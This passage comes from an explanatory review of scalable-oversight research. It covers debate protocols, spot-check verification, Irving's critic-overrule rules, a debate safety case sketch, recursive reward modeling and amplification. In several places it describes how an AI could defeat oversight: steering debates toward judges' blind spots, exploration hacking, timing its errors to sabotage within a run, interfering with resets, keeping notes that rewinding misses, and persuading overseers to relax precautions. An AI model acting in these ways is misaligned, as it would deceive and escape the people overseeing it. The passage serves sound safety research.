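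Debate relies on two AIs of similar ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues instead have the verifier question a single AI. They require the computation to be robust, as defined earlier, against a fraction ε of wrong human answers.

In the most efficient version of the method, the AI records every human answer it claims to have relied on and commits to the list with a cryptographic fingerprint, so it can't change the list later. It then proves that its conclusion follows from the list. The verifier picks entries at random and puts the same questions to real people. If the conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of the entries must be wrong. With ε = 1%, 459 random checks then have at least a 99% chance of finding a wrong entry, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten billion.

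Robustness is a stricter condition than a low ρ. The contract with one decisive signature has a ρ of 2.5, but it isn't robust to even one wrong answer. Li and colleagues point out that an argument robust to a fraction ε of wrong answers has a ρ of at most about 1/ε, because weighting all the answers equally is then enough.

Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no general method can check all computations that consult a random oracle, whose answers follow no pattern, while asking the oracle far fewer questions than the computation itself asks. This holds even if the verifier can question the AI over many rounds, and even if the method only has to stop cheats with limited computing power. The reason is that a computation's result may depend on a single answer. A verifier that checks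 1,000 of a million answers at random has a 0.1% chance of checking the one that matters. In debate, an opponent who knows which answer is wrong can point to it.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible source of answers. It doesn't show that human judgment is equally hard to check, because people's answers follow patterns. Chen and colleagues show, for example, that one question is enough if the source's answers fit a simple algebraic formula, but nobody has such a formula for human judgment.

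*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work of checking by using the fact that developers can restore an AI to a saved state. The verifier asks about one entry, rewinds the AI and asks about another, so the AI can't adapt its answers to earlier questions. Rewinding replaces the cryptography, but the method fails if the AI can store notes somewhere that rewinding doesn't erase. In a test on computations that consulted a digit classifier up to 67 million times, the verifier consulted it a median of about 76 times. On the largest computation, checking took an eighth as long as redoing the work, not counting a one-time set-up.

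The test confirmed only that the results followed from the classifier's answers. It used the same kind of error-prone judge as the first debate experiment.

Spot checks also depend on secrecy, because an AI that knows which entries the verifier will check can put its false answers elsewhere. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) uses a secret key to hide which entries will be checked. The AI can then attach a short proof to its work and update the proof as the task continues. Goldwasser and Kalai also prove that if the checking rule is public and involves no randomness, and the public set-up information is short, an AI can cheat even on a simple majority vote unless the number of answers checked grows in proportion to the size of the vote.

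They propose instead that the source of each answer sign it digitally. Anyone can then check the result without asking further questions, even if a single answer decides it. A signature shows that a reviewer gave the answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

### Which claims are stable?

Claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence tend to be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give empirical science and legal arguments as examples. They also suggest that AIs could make some claims more stable by arguing for them differently. For example, Alice would struggle to show that a large program is correct by defending every line, but she can supply many tests of its behaviour. Bob may doubt that any one test proves much and still accept that the program probably works.

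Long proofs are unstable because every step has to hold. The claim that none of a program's 1,000 functions has a security flaw is also unstable, because a flaw in any one function makes it false. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose requiring proofs that a computer can check and using debate only for less precise claims. They call it an optimistic hope that every relevant problem falls into one of these two groups.

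Some important claims probably fall into neither category. The physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano studied were long chains of informal steps. An argument that an AI will behave safely in each of 1,000 situations has the same structure as a long proof, but no computer can check the judgments in it.

Developers can try to stabilise such an argument by gathering several pieces of evidence for each step and taking a vote. Suppose the eleven reviewers from the earlier table judge every step of a 100-step argument. The majority judges all 100 steps correctly about 97% of the time if the reviewers' errors are independent, but about 0.6% of the time if they share the blind spot on 5% of steps.

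Whether the evidence is independent affects safety as well as usefulness. Prover-estimator debate is safe without stability, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that anyone who uses voting to create stability must separately establish that the evidence is independent, which the protocol doesn't check. If Alice presents ten reports that all rely on the same faulty dataset, the vote may look decisive even though the conclusion is false.

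### Wrong answers at the bottom

Every guarantee so far in this section depends on the human judge's final answers being correct. Random slips in those answers are fairly easy to correct for. If people slip on 1% of questions, an honest AI has about a 99% chance of failing at least one of 459 spot checks. If five people answer each question and the majority decides, that chance falls to about 0.5%.

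Stable arguments can also correct random errors by themselves. Suppose 66 of 99 subclaims hold at every step of the five-level argument. If people misjudge 10% of the questions at the bottom, with each error independent of the others, a true claim one level up is judged false less than once in 5,000 times. At the next level up, almost no errors remain.

A small share of wrong answers can still reverse the conclusion if they fall in the worst places. Reversing one true claim takes 17 wrong answers among the subclaims below it, and reversing each of those takes another 17. Over five levels, the final conclusion can be reversed by 17⁵ (about 1.4 million) wrong answers, or 0.015% of the 9.5 billion answers at the bottom. More generally, if each answer at the bottom is wrong with probability ε and the errors can be correlated, stability guarantees only that the conclusion is wrong with probability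 at most ρ^d × ε. With ρ = 4 and five levels (d = 5), an error rate of 0.01% at the bottom allows an error rate of up to about 10% at the top.

An AI might be able to arrange errors in this way, because Alice can look for ways to split each claim that lead to questions the judge gets wrong. An honest opponent can object that a split is too sensitive, but a split that isn't too sensitive can still rely on the judge's mistakes.

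Suppose all 66 supporting studies use the same faulty statistical method and most judges think the method is sound. Whichever study Bob picks, the judge will approve it. The AIs could make the shared assumption explicit, so that the conclusion requires both a sound method and a majority of studies. This raises ρ only from 3.9 to 4.9, and Bob would check the method about 20% of the time. But the judge would approve the method too, and repeating the debate would give the same result.

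Debate tries to imitate an ideal procedure in which people answer every question themselves. Irving similarly argues that this procedure can be unsafe when people are systematically biased, even if training makes the AIs follow it.

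## What if the judge is consistently wrong on questions nobody can identify?

A judge who wrongly trusts a statistical method will approve it in every debate, however often the AIs repeat the argument. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a change to the debate rules that could limit the damage from such mistakes, even if nobody knows which questions they affect.

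Theorems about debate usually assume that the full procedure, in which people answer every question, would give a safe result. The procedure's designer then has to allow for every mistake people make, which Irving considers a lot to ask. He instead starts with a procedure that would be safe if people made no mistakes, or perhaps only random ones, but isn't safe with real people. He then assumes a limit on their mistakes and looks for rules that make debate safe within that limit.

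### Letting the critic overrule people

The assumption is that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ (mu):

P(people are wrong about x) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ

The assumption allows judges to be systematically wrong on up to a fraction ε of the questions, and nobody has to know which ones. The errors can all lean the same way, every judge can share them, and an AI may know exactly where they occur. UK AISI lists limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the causes of systematic error. The assumption covers errors from all these causes, as long as their combined share stays within ε. Irving hopes that developers can handle errors in known places by other means.

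As before, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. But Bob may now choose any set of questions whose total probability under μ is at most ε. If the debate reaches a question in his set, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. Alice wins only if her claim still stands.

Suppose Alice's claim is false, but people's mistakes would lead them to accept it. Bob can choose exactly the questions that people get wrong, since these fit within his limit, and correct the answers. The debate then goes as it would with a perfect judge, and Alice loses.

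A dishonest Bob can abuse this power by overwriting correct answers, so a true claim wins only if its support survives every set of changes that the limit allows. People also make mistakes, so a true claim is sure to win only if its support could survive wrong answers on 2ε of the questions, half from people and half from Bob.

A claim that loses a debate may still be true. In the discussion of UK AISI's alignment agenda, Irving says the aim is to detect when some choice of wrong answers could reverse the result, and to report uncertainty in that case. One way would be to run two debates, with Alice defending the claim in one and its denial in the other. If she loses both, the result is "uncertain". As long as the assumption holds and Bob plays well, she can't win both, because one of the two claims is false.

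### One answer against many

Suppose μ covers 10,000 questions, all equally likely, and ε is 0.1%. Bob can then overwrite ten answers. If the claim that a drug is safe depends on one specialist's answer, he overwrites that answer and wins. If it depends on 66 of 99 studies, he would have to discredit 17 of them, which is more than he can overwrite, so Alice wins.

| What the claim rests on | Answers Bob must overwrite | ε = 0.1% (10 answers) | ε = 0.2% (20 answers) | ε = 0.5% (50 answers) |
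|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | Loses | Loses | Loses |
| 50 of 99 studies | 1 | Loses | Loses | Loses |
| 66 of 99 studies | 17 | Wins | Loses | Loses |
| All 99 studies | 50 | Wins | Wins | Loses |

The reasoning behind the 66 studies is that if people are wrong about at most ten questions on the whole list, they can't be wrong about the 17 studies it would take to make the claim false.

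Alice needs evidence from different questions, because Bob overwrites the answer to a question no matter how many people gave it. Asking 1,000 specialists the same question about the drug would help her no more than asking one. This is the right way to treat an error that the specialists share, since a bigger poll would only repeat it.

Even then, the limit ε must be large enough to cover the shared errors. If all 66 studies use a faulty method that judges trust, people are wrong on at least 0.66% of the questions. With ε set at 0.1%, the assumption is false and Alice can win with a false claim. Raising ε to 1% would cover the errors, but Bob could then overwrite 100 answers, so no claim resting on 99 studies could win.

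Chen and colleagues also require conclusions to hold even if a fraction of the answers are wrong, but they measure that fraction over the answers a computation uses. Irving measures it over the questions in μ, which may include very few of the questions that come up in a particular debate.

### A frozen copy of the critic

To follow these rules exactly, Bob would have to hand over a list of every possible question, marking the ones he rejects. Even if questions were only 300 bits long, or about 40 characters, the list would need about 10⁹⁰ entries. If he instead decided question by question during the debate, he could reject whatever Alice relied on and claim afterwards that he had stayed within his limit.

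Irving borrows a solution from cross-examination, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*, their account of debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019. Dishonest debaters often exploited ambiguous words. In a debate about a melting ice cube with an air bubble inside, for instance, a debater could wait until late in the argument to decide whether "density" had included the bubble. Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater as they were when they first used the word. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. Developers can save and restore an AI to do this, but people can't be copied, so the researchers approximated it with teams of two.

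In Irving's version, the copy is called Cliff:

1. Bob reads the claim under debate, and the developers save a copy of his state.
2. They draw questions from μ and ask Cliff which ones he would reject, to check that the share is no higher than ε.
3. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever they reach a question for a human, Cliff says whether to reject it. If he does, Bob supplies the answer.

The developers reset Cliff after every question, so his decisions can't depend on earlier questions. Alice and Bob both know how he will decide. The check in step 2 needs no human judgment and is easy to run if developers can sample from μ. With ε at 1%, Cliff should reject at most about 100 of 10,000 sampled questions, so if he rejects twice as many as he should, the developers will see about 200 rejections.

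The difficulty is that Cliff needs a policy, before the debate begins, for every mistake people might make anywhere in an enormous argument. Irving suggests that developers might build Cliff up gradually as the debate moves down through the subclaims, but doesn't know how. They can't simply give each of ten branches a tenth of the limit, because the same question may come up in several branches.

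The result that Alice wins exactly when she has a robust argument also assumes that both AIs have unlimited computing power. Real AIs can consider only sets of questions that they can describe compactly. Irving's intuition is that something useful would still hold, "but not with confidence". The Alignment Project's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists research problems that the fund wants to support, including whether Bob could block questions that exploit systematic bias in prover-estimator debate.

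### Which questions should count?

Irving doesn't specify the distribution μ but gives two candidates. A natural distribution might consist of the questions people normally receive. The induced distribution consists of the questions that trained AIs bring to the judge at the end of their debates. Developers can always learn the induced distribution by watching the AIs, but they may not know the natural one.

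The final questions in debates can be very different from the questions people normally receive. Suppose people are wrong on every question that contains a certain statistical trap and right on all others. If one in 2,000 of the questions they normally receive contains the trap, they get 0.05% of those questions wrong. But if the AIs learn to steer 80% of their debates towards the trap, the judge gets 80% of the final questions wrong. Training on human judgments tends to produce this kind of shift, because it rewards whatever people overrate.

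Bob's power to overrule people helps with this, but the choice of μ creates a dilemma. If μ is the natural distribution and ε is 0.1%, Bob can reject every question that contains the trap, and false claims still lose. But he can also overwrite every answer on any other subject that makes up less than 0.1% of ordinary questions, which includes most specialised subjects. True claims about these subjects can't win, so debate is safe but not very useful.

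If μ is the induced distribution for the claim under debate, Bob can overwrite only one in 1,000 of the questions likely to come up. True claims can then win, but this assumes that people are wrong on at most 0.1% of these questions, which is badly mistaken. Debate is therefore useful if people happen to be reliable on the questions it leads to, but otherwise unsafe.

In the comments on UK AISI's online post about the debate safety case, the computer engineer Wei Dai raises a related worry about questions that people have never considered. People may give confused answers or need years of philosophical reflection, and an AI may find inputs that manipulate them. Irving answers with an analogy to Newtonian physics, which fails at very high speeds. Physicists knew the range in which they had tested it long before they had a better theory. Similarly, a debate might establish that a question lies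 outside the range where people are reliable, even if it can't establish the answer.

This would limit what people can get from an AI, which might know the answer but be unable to convince a judge who is right to be cautious. Irving thinks this limit may be acceptable in practice. Dai is less hopeful, because nobody can say precisely where our philosophical ideas are reliable, and an adversary could exploit the places where they aren't. The analogy is most convincing for subjects with a record of tests. Physicists could list the speeds they had measured, but there is no comparable list for judgments about whether a new kind of AI is safe.

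### The halting-oracle objection

Dai also objected to Irving's protocol itself. In the example, people are replaced with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually halt, which no algorithm can determine for every program. Alice claims that a program never halts, and μ makes every program equally likely. Bob can overwrite the oracle's answers about this program and every other program relevant to it, because together they are a tiny share of all programs. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle's help, even though the oracle never makes a mistake.

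About 10³⁰¹ programs are 1,000 bits long. With ε at 1%, Bob can overwrite about 10²⁹⁹ answers, and he may need only a few thousand. Making ε a trillion times smaller would still leave him far more than that. Alice could ask about thousands of lightly disguised copies of the program, but Bob could reject all of those too.

Human questions have the same problem. The natural distribution contains an enormous number of questions, and those about any one drug may together make up less than a millionth of it. The 66 studies in the example protected Alice's claim only because the list had 10,000 questions. With ten million questions and the same ε, Bob could overwrite 10,000 answers.

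Dai's argument depends on Bob choosing which answers to reject after seeing the claim, and the version with Cliff allows this. In the same comment, Dai asked how anyone could set ε and which kinds of claims have robust arguments. Irving's reply addressed only the first question. The objection therefore still applies to the protocol as Irving wrote it, at least when μ is broad.

A few changes might weaken it. Developers could choose μ to cover only the questions relevant to the claim, but this brings back the danger that people are unreliable on exactly those questions. Limiting Bob's computing power would do little, because "reject every question about this program" is a very short rule.

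Another option would be to make Bob choose his set before he sees the claim. People's mistakes don't depend on which claim is under debate, so an honest Bob could in principle still choose exactly the questions they get wrong. A dishonest Bob could no longer target a particular claim, but he could target a whole subject. For example, if developers want to debate AI safety and questions about it make up less than ε of μ, he could reject all of those questions. This option therefore works only if μ is spread across the subjects that matter. It also makes Cliff's task harder, since he would have to know people's mistakes on every subject at once.

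A more ambitious change would restrict what Bob can write. If people's answers to other questions imply that a drug is safe, perhaps Bob should have to explain why those answers don't count. Irving's rules let him write anything in the questions he rejects. Li and colleagues note that all earlier theory of debate treats human judgment as a black box, so little work exists on how one human answer constrains another.

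Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that the assumption oversimplifies how people behave. Someone who is tired, rushed or flattered may get a question wrong that they would otherwise get right. Some of these influences cause scattered errors, while others, such as manipulation, push errors in a predictable direction. A single ε for each distribution of questions does not distinguish between the two. It can still serve as an upper limit, but only if it is high enough to cover the conditions in which people judge worst.

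### From an error rate to a safety argument

Even a proven limit on errors doesn't show that an AI is safe to use, because a few errors may be enough to cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues try to connect the two in their safety case sketch. They imagine a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take people 5 to 15 days. The argument depends on four claims:

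1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the AI makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the AI is in use, continued training keeps its error rate from drifting past ε.
4. An AI with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

These fractions measure the AI's mistakes, whereas Irving's ε measures people's. The two can differ greatly, because even a stable argument can turn a small share of wrong human answers into a much larger share of wrong conclusions.

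The first claim has its own large gap. An AI might avoid trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and know of no reliable way to rule it out.

Human judgment matters most for the second claim, which requires people to judge well enough that the full procedure debate imitates reaches the truth. Because asking people every time would be too expensive, a model trained to imitate them judges most debates. The argument therefore has to limit both people's systematic error and how often the model disagrees with them. If people are wrong on 1% of questions and the model disagrees with them on another 1%, the model may be wrong on 2%.

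Both limits must hold for the questions that debates bring to the judge, so the sketch has the same problem with μ as Irving's protocol. UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and suggests letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. It also hopes that moral and emotional biases matter less in AI research than elsewhere. But Irving says people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work. If an AI's task is to invent such schemes, this bias would affect the judgments that matter most.

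### Many small decisions and one disastrous one

The third and fourth claims require a low-stakes setting. Suppose one decision can cause a loss of at most c, and developers retrain the AI after every k decisions. The setting is low-stakes if c × k is small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over T decisions grows no faster than c × k × √T.

If a bad decision costs at most £100 and developers retrain after every 100 decisions, the loss over a million decisions is on the order of £10 million, or £10 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the average falls to £1 per decision. But if one decision could cost £10 billion, the average loss over the first million decisions could be on the order of £1 billion per decision. Biased judges increase the loss further, because retraining can't remove mistakes that the judges approve.

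To keep the stakes low, Buhl and colleagues put the AI in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time. At the end it sends out a research paper, and the developers reset everything. They use the paper only if it survives several debates about whether it contains false claims. Repeating the debate works well against random errors, since a false paper that passes one debate 20% of the time would pass five in a row only 0.03% of the time. But if the paper depends on something that judges always get wrong, it passes all five.

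The developers then estimate how many bad actions sabotage would require, and how likely the AI is to take that many before the reset. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of sabotage in a given run is about one in nine million.

An AI that chooses when to make its mistakes could do far more harm with the same error rate. Over 100 runs, it could behave perfectly in 90 and take ten bad actions in each of the other ten. It would still be wrong only 0.1% of the time but succeed at sabotage ten times. UK AISI describes this as the worst case for safety and points out that standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed.

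Buhl and colleagues allow for it by assuming that each error does as much harm as possible, and they rely on the resets to stop the AI from coordinating its errors across runs. The resets might not prevent this, since the AI could interfere with them, or separate copies could coordinate without communicating because they reason alike. In the example, however, the AI only needs to make its ten mistakes in the same run, so developers need to limit errors in each run as well as on average.

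If a single bad action is enough to cause a disaster, an AI with a 0.1% error rate has a 63% chance of causing one within 1,000 actions. Lowering that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 actions. The fourth claim fails because the setting is no longer low-stakes, and the third fails because developers can't retrain the AI once it has caused the disaster.

UK AISI hopes to extend the argument to such settings, partly because people may be less likely to miss severe errors than minor ones. This seems plausible for accidents, since a collapsed bridge is easier to notice than a crack. It is much less plausible if an AI is searching for severe errors that people miss. One of the researchers agreed in the discussion that, even for low-stakes settings, the fourth claim was the weakest part of the sketch. People might not keep to the planned precautions, for instance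 if the AI persuaded them to be less careful.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases in established industries help engineers find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment safety cases mostly try to justify a system after its developers have built it. This difference matters for human input because judges who are reliable enough when an AI is released may not be reliable enough a year later.

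### Deviations too small to count as errors

Irving's assumption and the safety case are both about how many answers are wrong, so they don't cover the slanted reports that Holland and colleagues studied. Each report stays within the judge's tolerance and the verdict can be correct every time, but the effect of the slant builds up over many rounds. In one of their examples, an AI argues correctly that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses evidence that suggests neglected maintenance was to blame, a question nobody asked it to assess.

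Such a slant is easier to detect over many rounds, because honest errors mostly cancel out while a steady slant remains. Holland and colleagues therefore let the opposing AI object to a persistent slant over a series of rounds, even if every report is within the tolerance. A longer series makes smaller slants detectable, but the verifier has to do more work to check an objection. Holland and colleagues' guarantee covers only a steady slant in the reported probabilities, so an AI might still influence people by choosing which true evidence to present.

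## Do errors grow or shrink when each AI helps people judge the next one?

Small errors can build up from one AI to the next, just as a slight slant can over many rounds of debate. In recursive reward modeling, AIs trained on human ratings help people rate harder work, so their mistakes can affect the ratings that train the next AIs.

### How recursive reward modeling works

Leike and colleagues proposed the method for results that people can't evaluate unaided, such as machine code, a corporate network or the effects of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem. They assume that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. People train the first AI without help, on a task they can judge themselves. At each later step, the previous AI might summarise data, supply background information or solve small problems for the person judging. The new AI then learns from that person's ratings,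 as in RLHF.

Suppose people want to train an AI to run experiments and write a research paper. One AI assistant could check the experiments, and another could check whether the paper reports them accurately. Both jobs are narrower than writing the paper, so AIs should be easier to train for them. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which each manager evaluates only the people who report to them, with help from other teams.

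The argument for safety resembles a proof by induction. People can align the first AI because they can judge its work. If every aligned AI makes people good enough judges to align the next one, then the whole series is aligned. But real AIs are only approximately aligned, so the argument depends on errors not growing from one AI to the next. If an AI that errs on 2% of questions always leads to a successor that errs on at most 2%, the argument works for any number of AIs. If the successor errs on 3%, someone has to show how often the AI after it will err, and so on.

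Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether one AI's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next. They suggest that groups of AIs, or AIs trained to look for mistakes, might reduce the errors.

### A simple model of growing errors

A formula makes the question more exact:

next error = a × current error + b

Here a is how much of one AI's error reaches the next, and b is the new error each level adds. The formula is only an illustration, since no one has measured a or b for recursive reward modeling. It also treats them as constants, although each AI does a different task.

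If b is 1% and the first AI has no assistant, the error at each level is:

| a | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 4.1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | Keeps growing |
| 1.5 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 13.2% | Over 100% | Keeps growing |

When a is below 1, the error settles at b/(1 − a). When a is 1.5, the formula's result passes 100% at the tenth level. No AI can be wrong more than 100% of the time, so the induction argument gives no reason to expect the tenth AI to work well, though it still might.

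Keeping *a* below 1 isn't always enough, because at *a* = 0.99 the error still rises slowly towards 100%. A large *a* may be tolerable if the chain is short, since three levels at *a* = 1.5 end with a smaller error than ten levels at *a* = 0.9.

The value of a depends partly on how people use the help. If a person catches half of an assistant's mistakes and each missed mistake spoils one rating, a is 0.5. If each rating relies on ten separate checks and one wrong check spoils it, a is close to 10. With training, a can be much higher, as in the earlier best-of-n example, where a 1% error rate among raters became a 63% chance of picking a mistake.

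The new error, b, includes people's misjudgements and anything that nobody thought to check. Leike and colleagues warn that if people leave out one aspect of a task, the new AI might optimise that aspect in an arbitrary direction. For instance, an AI that writes research papers might learn to cut corners on data storage if no assistant checked it. They suggest having one AI propose a list of things to evaluate and another point out what is missing.

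### Which errors does the next AI inherit?

An AI doesn't copy all of its supervisor's mistakes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyses linear learners, such as a simple final layer on top of a fixed neural network, trained on labels from weaker supervisors. In the paper's main case, the student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. Suppose a supervisor overrates long answers and also makes scattered mistakes about obscure names. A student that can measure length but can't tell the names apart will copy the first error in full and average away much of the second.

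In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different situations. The student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second, because the student can represent the supervisors' largest error only in the second. A supervisor's accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether errors will shrink or grow.

Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data can't always show whether training on a supervisor's labels will reduce the error. They describe two worlds in which the supervisors give the same labels and the student learns exactly the same thing, but the correct answers differ. Training on the first supervisor's labels reduces the error in one world and increases it in the other. Without any correct answers, any method for telling the two worlds apart will be right at most half the time in at least one of them. A modest number of correct answers can be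 enough to choose between supervisors, because the number needed doesn't grow with the size of the student. But recursive reward modeling is meant for tasks where people struggle to find even a few correct answers.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about trust. In its model, an agent that can't tell two inputs apart may discover that its supervisor can, if the supervisor responds to them differently. But the agent still can't check whether those responses are right. People who rely on an assistant with sharper perception are in much the same position. Adding a third AI to check the assistant doesn't solve the problem, because people would then need a way to check the third AI.

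### Experiments with chains of AIs

Some recent experiments train a series of AIs in which each student becomes the next teacher. They test how errors pass from one model to another, but the teachers supply answers or example behaviour rather than helping a person judge.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained such a chain on chess puzzles. It began with a 0.6-billion-parameter model that solved 6.9% of the puzzles and ended with a 14-billion-parameter model. In one version, each student learned from a random selection of its teacher's answers. In the other, a small network used the teacher's internal activity to predict which answers were right, and the student learned only from the answers predicted to be right. The table shows how many puzzles the final model solved.

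| How the 14-billion-parameter model learned | Random answers | Filtered answers |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the smallest model | 38.1% | 44.1% |
| Through a chain of models | 39.1% | 48.2% |

Errors did not build up in either chain, and filtering made the gains from chaining much larger. The filtered chain even scored higher than the 40.0% achieved by training on the same number of correct answers.

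Most of this benefit came from the choice of puzzles rather than from removing errors. The score hardly changed when Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles that the filter had chosen for direct training but replaced the teacher's answers with the official ones. The filter also had to learn from puzzles with known answers, and it worked less well when the researchers moved it to a different kind of task.

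Chaining doesn't always help. Burns and colleagues had found, also with chess puzzles, that passing through models of intermediate size could beat a single step, but in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), every chain ended slightly below direct training from the smallest expert. In the method this paper tested, the student learns from a teacher's guidance on the student's own attempts. At 14 billion parameters, for example, the best chain reached 76.8% and direct training 77.7%. Longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones, so each link seems to add a little error. The losses were small, though, unlike the explosive growth at a = 1.5.

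### Judging critiques of critiques

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested a form of recursion in which a person judges at the highest level. At the first level, a critic reads two answers to a question and gives their own answer. At the second, someone reads both answers and two critiques of them before answering. The third level adds two critiques of the critiques.

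Thirty-two graduates took part, most of them experienced at labelling data. When people did all the work, accuracy on school mathematics questions rose from 66% without critiques to 83%, 91% and 94% at successive levels of critique. Part of this gain came from putting more work into each question. A majority vote of people working alone, with about as much total effort as the third level, scored 86%.

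The researchers then had AIs write the answers and critiques for harder questions, and people made only the final judgment.

| Questions and AI | Person alone | Reads answers | Also reads critiques | Also reads critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller AI | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger AI | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller AI | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
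| English, larger AI | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

The AI's answers helped people a lot, but the extra levels helped much less, and accuracy fell at the last level in three of the four cases. Each test had 64 questions, and each drop was one to three questions, so the drops could be due to chance.

The choice of questions matters more for steady errors. Wen and colleagues left out questions that the AI always got right or always got wrong, because its answers to each one would all have been alike. This removed the questions on which the AI's error was completely steady, so the results can't show whether critiques help people notice such errors.

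Another part of the study suggests that AIs, at least, rarely notice errors shared by both answers they read. When a model with 14 billion parameters read two correct answers, it answered correctly 98% of the time. This fell to 56% when one of the answers was wrong and 1% when both were. The figures were almost the same at the higher levels. For shared errors, a was therefore close to 1, and further rounds of critique hardly reduced them.

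### Combining copies that sometimes fail

Paul Christiano, who worked on the original debate proposal, considered how errors grow in iterated amplification. In this method, several copies of an AI work together on a task too hard for one. Developers train a new AI to do what the group does, and copies of the new AI then form the next group. Recursive reward modeling is a version of this method in which the new AI learns from rewards.

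Suppose a task needs ten copies of an AI, each copy has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, and one failure spoils the result. The group then fails nearly 10% of the time. If developers train a new AI to imitate this group and repeat the process, failure soon becomes almost certain.

Christiano's remedy is reliability amplification. Three copies discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. They then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the group picks at random among the most popular. If one copy goes wrong, the other two can outvote it, provided that they recognise each other's good proposals. If each copy fails independently with probability ε, the chance that at least two fail is

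3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ ≈ 3ε²

A failure rate of 1% therefore falls to about 0.03%.

Whether this is enough depends on how the two steps combine. Suppose developers use three groups of ten copies and let the groups vote in the same way:

| Failure rate of one copy | Group of ten | Vote among three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| 0.35% | 3.4% | 0.35% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 2.6% |

Errors shrink at every level if a single copy fails less than about 0.35% of the time, and grow if it fails more often. At a starting rate of 1%, the next level would fail 2.6% of the time and the one after that 13%. In this example, a small improvement in the first AI could determine whether the whole series works.

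The ε² result requires the good copies to agree on an answer, which is hard when many answers are acceptable. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each copy picking at random. If the good copies can't agree, the bad answer looks no different from the rest, and voting can't bring the failure rate below 1%. Long tasks are harder still, because the copies need a shared plan that the others can continue if one fails. The result also requires the copies to be about equally capable, since a much more capable copy that goes wrong could win the others over.

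Most importantly, the copies must fail independently, as with any majority vote. Christiano's model also treats each copy as either good on every input or bad. Only the probability of being bad can vary, so the model doesn't cover three copies that are all slightly biased in the same direction.

Richard Möhn, an independent researcher, set out to test how overseer failures affect iterated amplification. In a first experiment with a very small model and easy tasks, the trained model became more reliable than the overseer it learned from, as one would expect if training averages out scattered errors. The other results mostly confirmed how the code worked or were useless because of mistakes in the set-up. Möhn left the field in 2020, and the project's published work doesn't include the planned tests with reinforcement learning.

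### Questions that every copy gets wrong

Some inputs might make every copy fail. For example, if a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage a project, it will probably persuade the others too. Christiano calls such an input an attack, and the attempt to defend against it security amplification.

The hope is that attacks have to be complicated. A group could break a complicated input into simple pieces, so that no copy ever sees enough of it to be persuaded. Christiano measures the complexity of a question by how unlikely it would be to come up if someone generated questions at random:

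complexity of Q = −log(probability of Q)

Suppose the simplest attack on one copy would come up once in a billion random questions. If the group can split every question into pieces that each come up more often than that, no copy receives an attack. An attack on the group then has to be more complicated than one that would work on a single copy. Developers could repeat the process until the simplest attack is too complicated for anyone to find.

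This requires that people, or the AIs that imitate them, are safe on all sufficiently simple questions. Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions contain no attack on a careful overseer, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions. He also accepts that his measure of complexity is provisional and that splitting up a task can make the result worse. For example, a translator who never sees a whole sentence will translate it badly.

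Even if it works, security amplification is a poor defence against ordinary bias. A preference for long or confident answers affects simple questions as well as complicated ones, so each copy would apply it to its own piece of the question.

### What if oversight has to succeed at every step?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how likely a chain of overseers is to succeed. They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a more capable AI that tries to defeat it. Each player has an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess, and the overseer's chance of winning is

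P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((AI's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

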